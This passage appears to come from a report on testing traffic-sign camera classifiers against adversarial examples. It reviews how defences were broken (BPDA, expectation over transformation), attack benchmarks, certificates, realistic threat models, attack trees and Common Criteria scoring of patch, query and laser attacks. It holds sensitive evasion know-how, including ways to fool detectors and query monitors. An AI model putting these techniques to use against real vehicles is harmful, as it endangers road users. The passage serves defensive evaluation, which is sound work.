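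AutoAttack can't be applied to detectors unchanged, because the DLR loss and FAB compare the class scores of a single prediction. Square Attack is easier to adapt, since it needs only a number to increase or decrease. Croce and Hein tested only classifiers, so a low success rate from an adapted attack on a detector isn't supported by a comparable track record.

### Defences that looked strong

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness against white-box attacks without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the model still had weak points but following the gradient no longer led to them. Some defences processed the image with a step that has no gradient, such as certain kinds of noise removal. Others added randomness, so the gradient differed each time, or passed the image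 through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

Athalye and colleagues found a way round each of these obstacles. Suppose that, before classifying an image, a camera's software cleans it with a filter that has no gradient. Because the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can run the image through the filter and classifier as normal, then calculate the gradient as if the filter had changed nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong at every step but good enough over many steps for the attack to work. The method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Against long chains of computation, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable so that the gradient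 neither vanishes nor explodes.

With these techniques they broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The six had accuracies between 0% and 9% when tested without additional adversarial training. One of the two defences without obfuscated gradients was Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it the right answers. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, close to 8/255.

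Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, without adapting it to any of them. For 48 models, accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The one exception differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts, which needed far more computation. One handwritten-digit model fell from a reported 64.25% to zero, while Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein also tested six randomised models, three of them at two budgets, averaging gradients as Athalye and colleagues had done. All nine accuracies were lower than reported.

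By then, almost every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation. To test whether these evaluations were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea. Using only existing tools, they showed that all thirteen were much weaker than claimed. The original developers had usually reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence instead of working out what would defeat their own.

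One of the thirteen, *k*-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the output jump, so the gradient at any point is almost no guide to the output a short distance away. The developers had tested it with 20 to 40 steps and claimed 50.0% accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, ran 100 steps, and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%. So the defence had removed the robustness that adversarial training would have given on its own. On another model with the same defence, AutoAttack had reduced accuracy to 18.50%. This was far below the 52.4% claimed for that model, but the difference between the two attacks' results suggests that a general-purpose tool can still miss much of what an attack built for the defence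 finds.

A second case shows why the goal of the attack matters as much as the search. The defence flagged an image as suspicious if adding random noise changed the model's scores in an unusual way, and its developers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. This method can detect PGD because PGD makes the model abnormally confident in the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues changed PGD's goal to matching the scores of an ordinary picture from another class. Detection fell to 17%, and then to zero once they also accounted for the noise.

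Adaptive attacks can be at least partly automated, despite an earlier conclusion that they cannot. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts. On 10 of 24 defences, it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better. A sensible tester would run such a tool and still read the defence's code.

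### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual standard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes a new defence and tests it under four other attack settings and then under AutoAttack, on the grounds that researchers widely consider AutoAttack the most reliable benchmark.

Researchers now test the attacks too. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 20 attacks, in 102 implementations, on five CIFAR-10 models and four models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each attack could run the model forwards or backwards at most 2,000 times per image. For every image, they recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found, then scored each attack by how close it came to that result across all limits on the size of the change. A score of 100% means that no other attack found a smaller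 change for any image.

In AttackBench, the two versions of APGD scored highest on CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel limit, at 97.6% and 97.5%. No attack reached 100% under any kind of limit, which supports running several together. Because the scores only compare attacks with each other, AttackBench will not reveal a weak point that every attack misses.

More worrying for an auditor, the same attack can be strong in one software library and weak in another. On ImageNet with a per-pixel limit, APGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library but only 39.1% in its inventors' own code. The inventors' code used the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used DLR. Under a different kind of limit on CIFAR-10, APGD dropped from 90.9% to about 26% in the ART library, which restarts the attack five times by default and so used up its allowance early. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some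 of which crashed the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which draws lessons from the benchmark, advises practitioners to audit an implementation before using it. A test report therefore needs to give the library, version, loss and number of restarts as well as the attack's name.

The main comparison of models is RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Reported figures for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 cover different selections of models. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives a range of 27% to 64%, *Auto-ART* (2026) lists one model at 66.1% in a snapshot from March, and the aggregator site CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page puts the best at 71.1%. The best result is real progress over the 44% that AutoAttack measured for Madry and colleagues' model. But that model still gets 29 images in 100 wrong under attack, and CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. None of these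 models would meet the 90% pass mark from BSI's trial on this dataset at this budget.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* compared robust CIFAR-10 models with normally trained models of the same design and found that every robust model was less accurate on unaltered images, by 4.8 to 7.8 points where the designs matched directly. A rule that pushed manufacturers towards high scores under PGD could therefore lead to cameras that misread more signs when no one is attacking them. People who favour the strongest attacks can answer that a tester should measure the weakness anyway and leave the trade-off to someone else. I don't think that answer is enough for a regulator, who has to set the pass mark.

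### Checking that an attack was run properly

Athalye and colleagues list signs that help to tell a robust model from a poorly run attack, and Tramèr and colleagues add the number of steps. A tester can turn them into checks:

| Check | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Run more steps, and restart from new random points | Accuracy barely changes | The search had not finished |
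| Remove the perturbation budget | Accuracy falls to zero | The attack or its code is faulty |
| Raise the budget in stages | Accuracy keeps falling | The search is stuck |
| Add a black-box attack | It does no better than the white-box attack | The gradient is misleading |
| Add a single-step attack | It does no better than the many-step attack | The many-step search is stuck |
| Try 100,000 random changes within the budget | They find nothing new | The gradient attack misses nearby weak points |

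The second check works because an attacker with no limit on how much they can change an image can replace a stop sign with something else entirely. If the model still answers "stop sign" for some images, the attack is not working properly. The fourth check works because a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, and more.

A small gap between attacks doesn't prove a fault. On Madry and colleagues' handwritten-digit model, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 88.56% and the better APGD version only to 90.57%, but nobody has shown that defence to be a sham. A gap of 12 points, as with *k*-Winners-Take-All, is a reason to stop and design a new attack. Passing every check doesn't prove that the attack was the best possible, and Athalye and colleagues say that their signs may not catch every case.

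The checks would have helped to interpret BSI's 21%. Running PGD for ten times as many steps would have shown whether the search had finished, and testing a few larger perturbation budgets would have shown whether accuracy kept falling to zero. Both take little extra work once the attack is set up.

### From attack results to failure rates

Safety engineers usually want a failure rate, such as one dangerous failure in so many hours. A 2023 survey of attacks and defences tried to estimate one. It tested models for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10 with eight kinds of attack, on 100 images each, and divided the number of misclassifications by the computing time in seconds. It treated the result as an upper bound on how often the model would fail in the real world, on the reasoning that dust, lens flare or a sensor fault could by chance act like an attack. The rates were roughly 0.1 failures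 per second for the digits and 100 for CIFAR-10. The survey concluded that no model it tested came close to meeting the limit of 10⁻⁹ per second, which it took from safety standards for life-threatening failures.

The failure rate under the strongest known attacks is not an upper bound, because attacks miss some failures. The attacks in the survey ran for only ten iterations, and the survey acknowledges that none is provably optimal. The rate of ordinary failures could also be higher, because low sun can change an image far more than the attacks were allowed to.

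The unit of the failure rate is also a problem. As the authors point out, a processor twice as fast would classify twice as many images per second and so double the failure rate. A defence that slows the model down would appear to make it safer. Safety standards are based on failures per hour of operation, and a car is not under attack for all of those hours. A misread image is also not in itself a dangerous failure of the car.

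The survey's conclusion may well be right, but the attacks aren't necessary to support it. Its digit model was 99.96% accurate on unaltered images. At one image per second, that means 4 × 10⁻⁴ errors per second, which is already 400,000 times the limit. Attack results can refute a claim that a model almost never fails under attack, but they can't establish that its failure rate is low.

### Certificates

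Proofs supply the lower limit that attack tests lack. If certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the model is right and a proof shows that no permitted change alters its answer, then

measured robust accuracy ≥ true worst-case accuracy ≥ certified accuracy.

When the upper and lower bounds on a model's worst-case accuracy are close, the tester knows that accuracy almost exactly. In an example from Croce and Hein, which used handwritten digits and a perturbation budget of 0.3, AutoAttack left one model with 93.96% accuracy and a proof guaranteed 93.32%. The true worst-case accuracy therefore lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. The range is usually much wider for larger colour images.

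Interval bound propagation is one way to obtain a proof. Each pixel gets a range, such as 172 to 188, instead of a single number, and the software calculates the range of every later value in the network. If one value can lie between 1 and 3 and another between 0 and 2, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0 and 6. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest score for every other label, no change within the budget can alter the answer. But the ranges widen from layer to layer, and the method needs special training and a lot of memory, which rules it out for many large models.

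Randomised smoothing suits larger models. The software adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the distance within which that answer cannot change as

*r* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ a cautious low estimate of the winner's share of the votes, *p*₂ a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, *r* is about 0.32. This is a Euclidean distance, and spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image it allows about 1.5 steps per value. The guarantee rests on a sample of votes, so it holds with high probability rather than certainty, and it applies to the smoothed model, which has to classify many noisy copies of every frame.

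Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet make a deployed model secure. A certificate shows only that the model gives the same answer for similar inputs. If an attacker has already altered a stop sign so that the model reads it as a speed limit sign, that wrong answer may also receive a certificate. They give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every image, which would receive a certificate every time. Certificates can also help an attacker narrow the search for adversarial examples by showing where there are none.

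The first objection matters much less in a test laboratory than on the road, where a car has no correct labels to check against. The tester knows the correct label of every image and can leave out certificates for wrong answers, so certified accuracy remains a valid lower bound for the test set.

A certificate also covers only the kind of change it was calculated for. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack", which researchers designed to break certified defences. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the image. A proof for changes of up to 8 steps per pixel does not cover a white sticker that changes some pixels by 200.

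## The case for testing with attacks real adversaries would use

A test at 8/255 assumes an attacker who can change every pixel of the camera's image but must keep each change too small to notice. Some security researchers doubt that many attackers work under this limit. They would rather test with attacks that a thief, vandal or saboteur is likely to try.

Part of the case for testing with realistic attacks is that time is limited. A team that spends nine of its ten testing weeks on an adaptive attack against the digital image has one week left for stickers, projectors and covered signs. Attackers have limited time too. Someone who can succeed with a roll of tape has no reason to learn to calculate a gradient, so the attacks a car faces on the road will tend to be the easiest ones that work.

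A test can also mislead if it uses an attack that real adversaries wouldn't. Suppose camera A keeps 60% accuracy against PGD at 8/255 and camera B keeps 40%, but a printed sticker fools A on half of all signs and B on a tenth. These figures are invented, but such a reversal is possible. A manufacturer who chooses by the PGD result will buy A, the camera that is easier to fool with a roadside sticker.

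### What attackers do to image classifiers

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues make an economic case for testing with realistic attacks. They argue that any attacker with enough resources will succeed, so a defence can only raise the attacker's costs, and a defender should start with the most likely threats. They add that the attacker also has to get past the other components of the system that contains the model.

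Facebook's defence against spam, for example, has four layers. The first checks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual activity, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines a post's content, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer caught them. The first layer would probably block an attack that sends thousands of queries in a short time.

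For a second case study, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector uses image classifiers to recognise features such as company logos. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages connected with the 40 most imitated sites. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were crude. Of the 100 pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 used cropping. Phishers have used methods like these for decades. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had calculated a gradient to make the pages, but they could not prove it.

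The choice of sample makes this result less surprising. The sample consisted of pages the detector was uncertain about. A successful gradient attack would probably have made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, which would have kept that page out of the sample. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses gradient attacks.

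The third case study was a 2021 competition to alter ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed contestant 608, but these counts leave out the people and time involved. The winners were two people who finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see how others did, so they worked for less than the full 42 days. Both entries relied on the contestants' knowledge of web pages.

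Academic papers rarely report such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used image data, 20% experimented on real machine-learning systems and 27% did not mention economics. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they add that only three papers gave a cost in dollars and none counted people's time.

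The paper also quotes Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, whose view partly undercuts the claim in its title. Berlin said that the expensive part for a criminal is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious features in common, not computing an adversarial example. If so, one published tool could make gradient attacks cheap for many people.

The argument is still made in other fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses it to question resource-intensive defences for systems that detect network intrusions. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the argument by saying that an attacker without gradients would search in much the same way, trying random changes and keeping the best. A gradient attack would then simulate that attacker's search in less time.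 This is plausible for someone who tweaks a file until it evades detection, but it doesn't cover an attacker who makes a large, obvious change that the test forbids.

### Why attackers rarely need invisible changes

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack and where the attacker's change to the input would have to be undetectable. They found no compelling example.

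The attackers in Gilmer and colleagues' own examples have much more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping or a thick border. A banned visitor trying to get past face recognition and human guards has to look like a real person, though not like themselves. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera. None of these attackers has to keep changes within 8 steps per pixel, yet Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that assumed a limit of this general kind.

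Few of those papers gave a real-world example. The most common was perhaps the altered stop sign, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can put a bag over the sign or knock it over. That takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle. Testing the perception model wouldn't catch this attack either, because a model that reports no stop sign when the sign is lying face down has made no mistake. The vehicle would need another source of information, such as a map showing where stop signs should be.

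Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since signs blow over in the wind. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

Human drivers will notice the bag, though, and someone may remove it within the hour. An attacker who wants only automated cars to fail, or wants the attack to keep working for weeks, would do better with a patch that people take for graffiti. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny, but they object to treating invisibility as a strict requirement. Testers therefore have reason to use visible stickers and patches of a size and type that passers-by would ignore, and to look for the most damaging pattern within those limits.

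### What access outsiders have

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems about what an outsider could access. The survey ran from April to July 2023. About half of the respondents had models in production, and 9.2% (about 25 people) worked for carmakers or their suppliers.

Only 4.1% reported that a third party could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. When the researchers dropped the need to obtain the model, the figure rose to 34.6%. They also compared the number of queries that outsiders could send with the number that published black-box attacks need:

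| Queries allowed | Share of practitioners | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | about 16% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. Most of the attacks need 100 to 1,000 queries, but few practitioners set a query limit in that range. An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, which make up about 24% of the sample, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. Another 7.4% of practitioners let outsiders submit inputs but not see the model or its outputs. Someone who sticks a patch on a stop sign and watches the traffic is in roughly that position, and would have to rely on a transfer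 attack.

The survey answers cover only the access practitioners know about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater. An engineer may truthfully answer that the company gives outsiders no access to the model, without thinking of a buyer who takes the camera apart. Grosse and colleagues also leave differences between applications to future work, so the survey's averages may not apply to cars.

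In the conference talk *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, Grosse (2024) listed reasons that practitioners in an earlier survey gave for calling evasion attacks irrelevant. Some said they controlled access to the data, some said the attack did not fit their use, and some doubted that an attacker existed. The first reason may hold for a company database, but not for a camera on a public road, where anyone can put something in front of the lens.

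### Strict rules for defences and loose ones for attacks

Researchers expect a new defence to withstand attackers who know exactly how it works. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers judge attacks far less strictly, and often accept a paper without asking how the attacker would get the access it assumes.

The main example is a 2023 paper on hiding improper access to hospital records. The attacker is assumed to be a doctor or nurse with white-box access to the software that flags suspicious requests. One week's log contains about 82,500 requests. An attacker who knew even 30% of them would know about 24,700, but a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe only about 140 in a week. An IT employee might have white-box access, but could probably bypass the software altogether.

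Eykholt and colleagues also object that attack papers usually ignore ordinary security measures around the model. They tested a monitor that stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm when a new query closely resembled any of them. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, it detected PGD in 93 of 100 trials and Square Attack in 87. An attacker could evade the monitor by sending enough harmless images between attack queries, but this would take extra queries.

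This criticism fits online services better than cars. An attacker can buy the same type of camera that the target car uses and query it in a garage, where nobody is monitoring. They then need to show the finished patch to the car only once.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, take the economic argument further and advise most companies against building robust models. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy *A* with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by *z*. If a fraction *p* of all inputs are attacks, and an error costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it, the two models do equally well when

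*z* = *A* · *p*.

The formula assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model makes no more errors under attack than at other times. Both assumptions favour the robust model. With *A* = 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model does more harm than good if it is more than 0.95 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model.

The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* lost at least 4.8 points of accuracy on ordinary images. If all errors are equally harmful, attacks would have to make up about 5% of inputs, or one image in 20, to justify that loss, and no car is likely to face that many. If an error under attack does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point falls to about one image in 19,000. Equal harm is a poor assumption for a car, because an attacker can pick the junction where a missed stop sign does the most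 damage.

Raff and colleagues use their own judgement to estimate how likely each kind of attack is against an average company. They rate black-box and grey-box evasion as realistic but white-box evasion as impractical, because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. They make an exception for models that a company ships to its users, since a motivated attacker can reverse-engineer the product. In their example, outsiders worked out which files the antivirus program Cylance trusted, copied text from that list into malicious files, and got them past the detector. A car's camera also ships to its users, so here the economic argument gives some support to white-box testing.

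### What incident records show

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. In their slides, they say they found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. But a keyword search could easily miss one, because a news report of a car running a stop sign probably wouldn't use either term.

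Eykholt and colleagues describe four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. None involved a vehicle, and in three of them security researchers found or demonstrated the weakness. In the fourth, in 2018, two fraudsters in China turned photographs into lifelike moving faces and fed them to a face recognition system through a phone modified to bypass its camera. They then issued fake tax invoices. The fraudsters didn't need to stay within a perturbation budget because they replaced the whole image.

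Germany's BSI evaluated 107 car-industry reports of vulnerabilities and incidents from February 2024 to March 2025, according to heise online's *BSI*, a news article on the agency's 2025 report. Most of the weaknesses required physical access or proximity, such as being within Bluetooth range, while 18 were reachable over the internet. Of the 59 reports that BSI classified by origin, 46 came from security analyses or research. BSI described criminal exploitation as still rather rare. The article mentions manipulated inputs to AI components and sensors as a risk but describes no criminal case.

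None of these accounts contains a confirmed malicious adversarial attack against a vehicle. There may still have been one, because none of the accounts describes a search specifically for attacks on vehicle perception. BSI's figures also suggest that recorded crimes are rare in car security generally, yet manufacturers still have to protect against conventional weaknesses that only researchers have exploited so far.

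### What the lack of recorded attacks can mean

Few recorded attacks could mean that few people want to carry them out, and the phishing evidence supports that reading, but phishers are a poor guide to how people would attack a car's perception system. Phishers work for profit and send out thousands of pages, so methods that take little effort suit them. Making a car miss a stop sign earns nothing directly. The people with a motive would be saboteurs, extortionists or the cargo thief whom Peri and Wool imagine, and they might put weeks of work into a single attack.

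Attackers also have few targets so far, because in most cars with sign recognition, a human driver can still see the stop sign and brake. As more cars drive without anyone watching the road, the same sticker could do more harm, and an attacker would have more reason to make one.

Investigators might also fail to recognise an attack. If the attacker peels off the sticker after a crash, the car's log may show only that the detector missed a sign, which also happens in bad light. Suppose investigators would recognise one such attack in 50. After 50 attacks, the chance that they had recognised none would be

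0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept a version of this point on their conference poster. They write that real attackers may compute gradients but that nobody can prove it yet, and they call for forensic methods to determine whether they do.

Even a complete record of attacks would cover only past attackers, while a car approved this year may still be on the road in 15 years. According to heise online, BSI cites the long life of vehicles and roads as a reason to adopt encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The same reasoning applies to perception models. PGD and Square Attack began as research methods, and anyone can now download them in a free software library.

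## The case for grading attacks through a vulnerability analysis

Anyone can download PGD, but an attacker still has to get the altered image it produces in front of a car's camera. Some security specialists therefore look for every way an attacker could make the perception system misclassify a sign, score the effort each one takes, and test all those that take no more than a stated level of effort.

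The tester uses the effort score only to choose which routes to test. For each route, the tester uses the strongest attack that an attacker using that route could make. If a printed patch falls within the stated level, the tester optimises its pattern as well as current methods allow. If changing every pixel by 8 steps requires access to the camera's cable, and that access is above the stated level, the tester leaves the attack out and records why.

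The main advantage is that the result describes an attacker. A carmaker can act on a finding that the camera withstood every known attack that takes a skilled person less than a month. A robust accuracy of 60% at 8/255 is harder to act on because it doesn't indicate who could cause the failures in the other 40% of cases. A regulator can also require a higher level of resistance for a camera that triggers the brakes than for one that only displays the speed limit.

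Tjoa, Buttinger and colleagues proposed such a process for AI systems in general. It combines a risk analysis, which includes the attacker's business case, with adversarial machine learning and ordinary penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the finished system. They describe it as a first draft and warn that penetration testing cannot guarantee security.

### Finding the routes

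The tester first states the harm to prevent, for example that a car drives past a stop sign without braking. The next job is to list what an attacker could reach:

- **The scene:** someone can put a patch on the sign, cover it, or project a false sign onto a wall.
- **The light:** someone can shine a lamp or laser towards the car.
- **The sensor:** someone standing next to a parked car can stick a film over the lens.
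- **The data line:** someone who opens the car can insert a board between the camera and the computer.
- **The model file:** someone who copies it from the control unit can run a white-box attack.
- **The update channel:** someone who intercepts an update may get the same file without touching a car.

An attacker can combine these places into routes, which testers often draw as an attack tree with the attacker's goal at the top and a branch for each way to reach it. For the patch, the attacker needs a pattern and a few minutes at the sign. The tree has three branches for getting the pattern: from a public model, from queries to a purchased camera, or from the stolen model file. A single attack may use several places on the list, as in the last branch.

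*Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2023) adapts attack trees to image classifiers by separating machine-learning steps, such as finding a pattern that fools the model, from conventional ones, such as copying a file. The difficulty of finding a pattern depends on the method that generates it, so the adapted tree includes a probability of success and the minimum number of queries.

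Attack papers are a good source of branches, but the tester has to check that an attacker could get the access each attack requires on the actual car.

### Leaving routes out

The tree soon has more branches than anyone can test. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, give a rule for pruning it. Testers can skip a route if another can cause at least as much harm and requires no more time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity or equipment. They wrote the rule for attacks on chips, such as disturbing the power supply to get past a password check, but it also works for cameras.

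An attacker who controls the camera's data line can erase a stop sign from the video with simple image editing, or calculate a perturbation of 8 steps per pixel that hides the sign from the detector. Erasing the sign does the same harm and takes less skill, so the tester can put off testing the perturbation. If the manufacturer later adds software that detects edited video, the perturbation may become the easiest remaining attack, and the tester will then have to test it.

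The patch stays in the plan even though putting a bag over the sign is easier than designing a patch, and no improvement to the camera would prevent it. The easier attack would make the patch irrelevant only if both caused the same harm, and a patch that passes for graffiti can stay up much longer than a bag.

Breier and Hou would exclude an attack route only if no attacker under consideration can get the necessary access, or if an easier route does the same harm and the manufacturer either cannot close that easier route or has accepted its risk. They reject the common argument that an attack can be excluded because it needs physical access, since owners, workshops and people who buy spare parts all have it.

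Each excluded attack needs a written record of the assumption that rules it out and of what would make the team reconsider. For an attack on the data line, the record might state that the camera authenticates its video, so the computer rejects altered frames, and that the team will reconsider if the supplier changes the camera. Without such a record, a reader can't tell whether the tester ruled out an attack or forgot it.

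The tester also rates the harm. ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, uses four harm levels, from negligible to severe, and combines them with feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. In its example table, an attack that causes severe harm gets a 5 if its feasibility is high and a 2 if it is very low. The harm rating depends on what happens on the road, so even a clever attack gets a low rating if it targets a camera used only to display speed limits.

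### Five factors and a total

The usual way to score effort comes from Common Criteria, the certification scheme for security products. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) calls the total "attack potential" and adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 2 weeks 2, 1 month 4, 2 months 7, 3 months 10, 4 months 13, 5 months 15, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
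| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Elapsed time runs from the first search for a weakness to the finished attack. Expertise means general skill, while knowledge of the target means information about this particular product. A design document that suppliers share under a confidentiality agreement, for example, counts as "restricted" knowledge.

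Opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many samples of the product they need. It is "easy" if the attack needs less than one day of access and fewer than ten samples, and "moderate" if it needs less than one month and fewer than a hundred samples. Standard equipment includes scripts from the internet. Specialised equipment takes some money or work to obtain, and bespoke equipment is custom-made, restricted or very expensive.

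The factors can partly replace one another. An expert may need a week where a proficient person needs two months, and the evaluator should score the combination that requires the least overall effort.

ISO/SAE 21434 includes a similar scale as an example, so the two standards can share a table of totals:

| Total | Attack potential needed (Common Criteria) | Attack feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
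| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | Very low |

"High" has nearly opposite meanings in the two columns. In Common Criteria it describes an attack that takes a lot of effort, while in ISO/SAE 21434 it describes one that takes little effort.

According to Breier and Hou, the example scale in ISO/SAE 21434 has only five steps for time and jumps from 4 points for up to a month to 17 for up to six months. An attack that takes six weeks therefore gets 7 points under Common Criteria and 17 under ISO/SAE 21434, which is enough to change its rating. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives a third version, with 10 points for up to six months. Because the scales differ, testers have to state in their report which one they used.

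ISO/SAE 21434 also offers two alternatives to the points, and both work badly for cameras. One rates attacks only by where they come from, with network attacks rated highly feasible and physical attacks very low. The other uses a formula from CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws. Breier and Hou show that a physical attack can score at most 0.91 in that formula, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. It isn't clear how to class a sticker on a sign, since the attacker touches neither the network nor the car. A team that classed it as physical would have to give it the lowest feasibility rating, even though the attack takes only a minute at the roadside.

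### How evaluators reach a verdict

Under Common Criteria, the developer claims that the product resists attacks up to a certain level. The evaluators list possible attacks, score each one on paper, and test them where necessary. The product fails if a single attack within the claimed level succeeds, however many others it withstands. For example, a product claimed to resist attacks up to High fails if an attack worth 21 points works.

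The claim also determines how widely the evaluators search. Under Common Criteria, they should search conference papers and university theses for a claim of Enhanced-Basic or higher. For a claim of Basic, they can rely on security bulletins and mailing lists, although they may need to search further to keep up to date. Relying on bulletins and mailing lists alone is risky for perception models, because most of the known attacks first appeared in conference papers.

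Evaluators also report weaknesses just above the claimed level. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from Sweden's defence procurement agency, limits this duty to the next level up, since evaluators will usually not recognise weaknesses that take far more effort to exploit. It helps a carmaker to know that a camera resists every attack rated up to 19 points but fails against one rated at 20, because the carmaker can expect that attack to get easier.

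### Three attacks on a traffic-sign camera

The following scores on this scale are illustrative estimates for three attacks that hide a stop sign from the same commercial camera. Each attack has two scores, one for an attacker who has to develop the method and one for a follower who finds working code and instructions for it online.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
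|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch, first attacker | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Printed patch, follower | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Query attack, first attacker | 10 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 21 |
| Query attack, follower | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Laser attack, first attacker | 17 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 39 |
| Laser attack, follower | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 21 |

For the printed patch, the attacker optimises a pattern against a public sign detector and hopes it transfers to the camera. An expert might need two months to find a method that survives printing, distance and changing light. The attacker needs a computer and a printer, but no inside information.

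The pattern may not transfer from the public model to the real one. The total measures how much effort the attack takes, not whether it works, so the tester still has to run it. However, the two models could be more alike than they seem. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers often save effort by starting from pre-trained models and external data. An attacker who guesses the right starting model has a better substitute for the real one.

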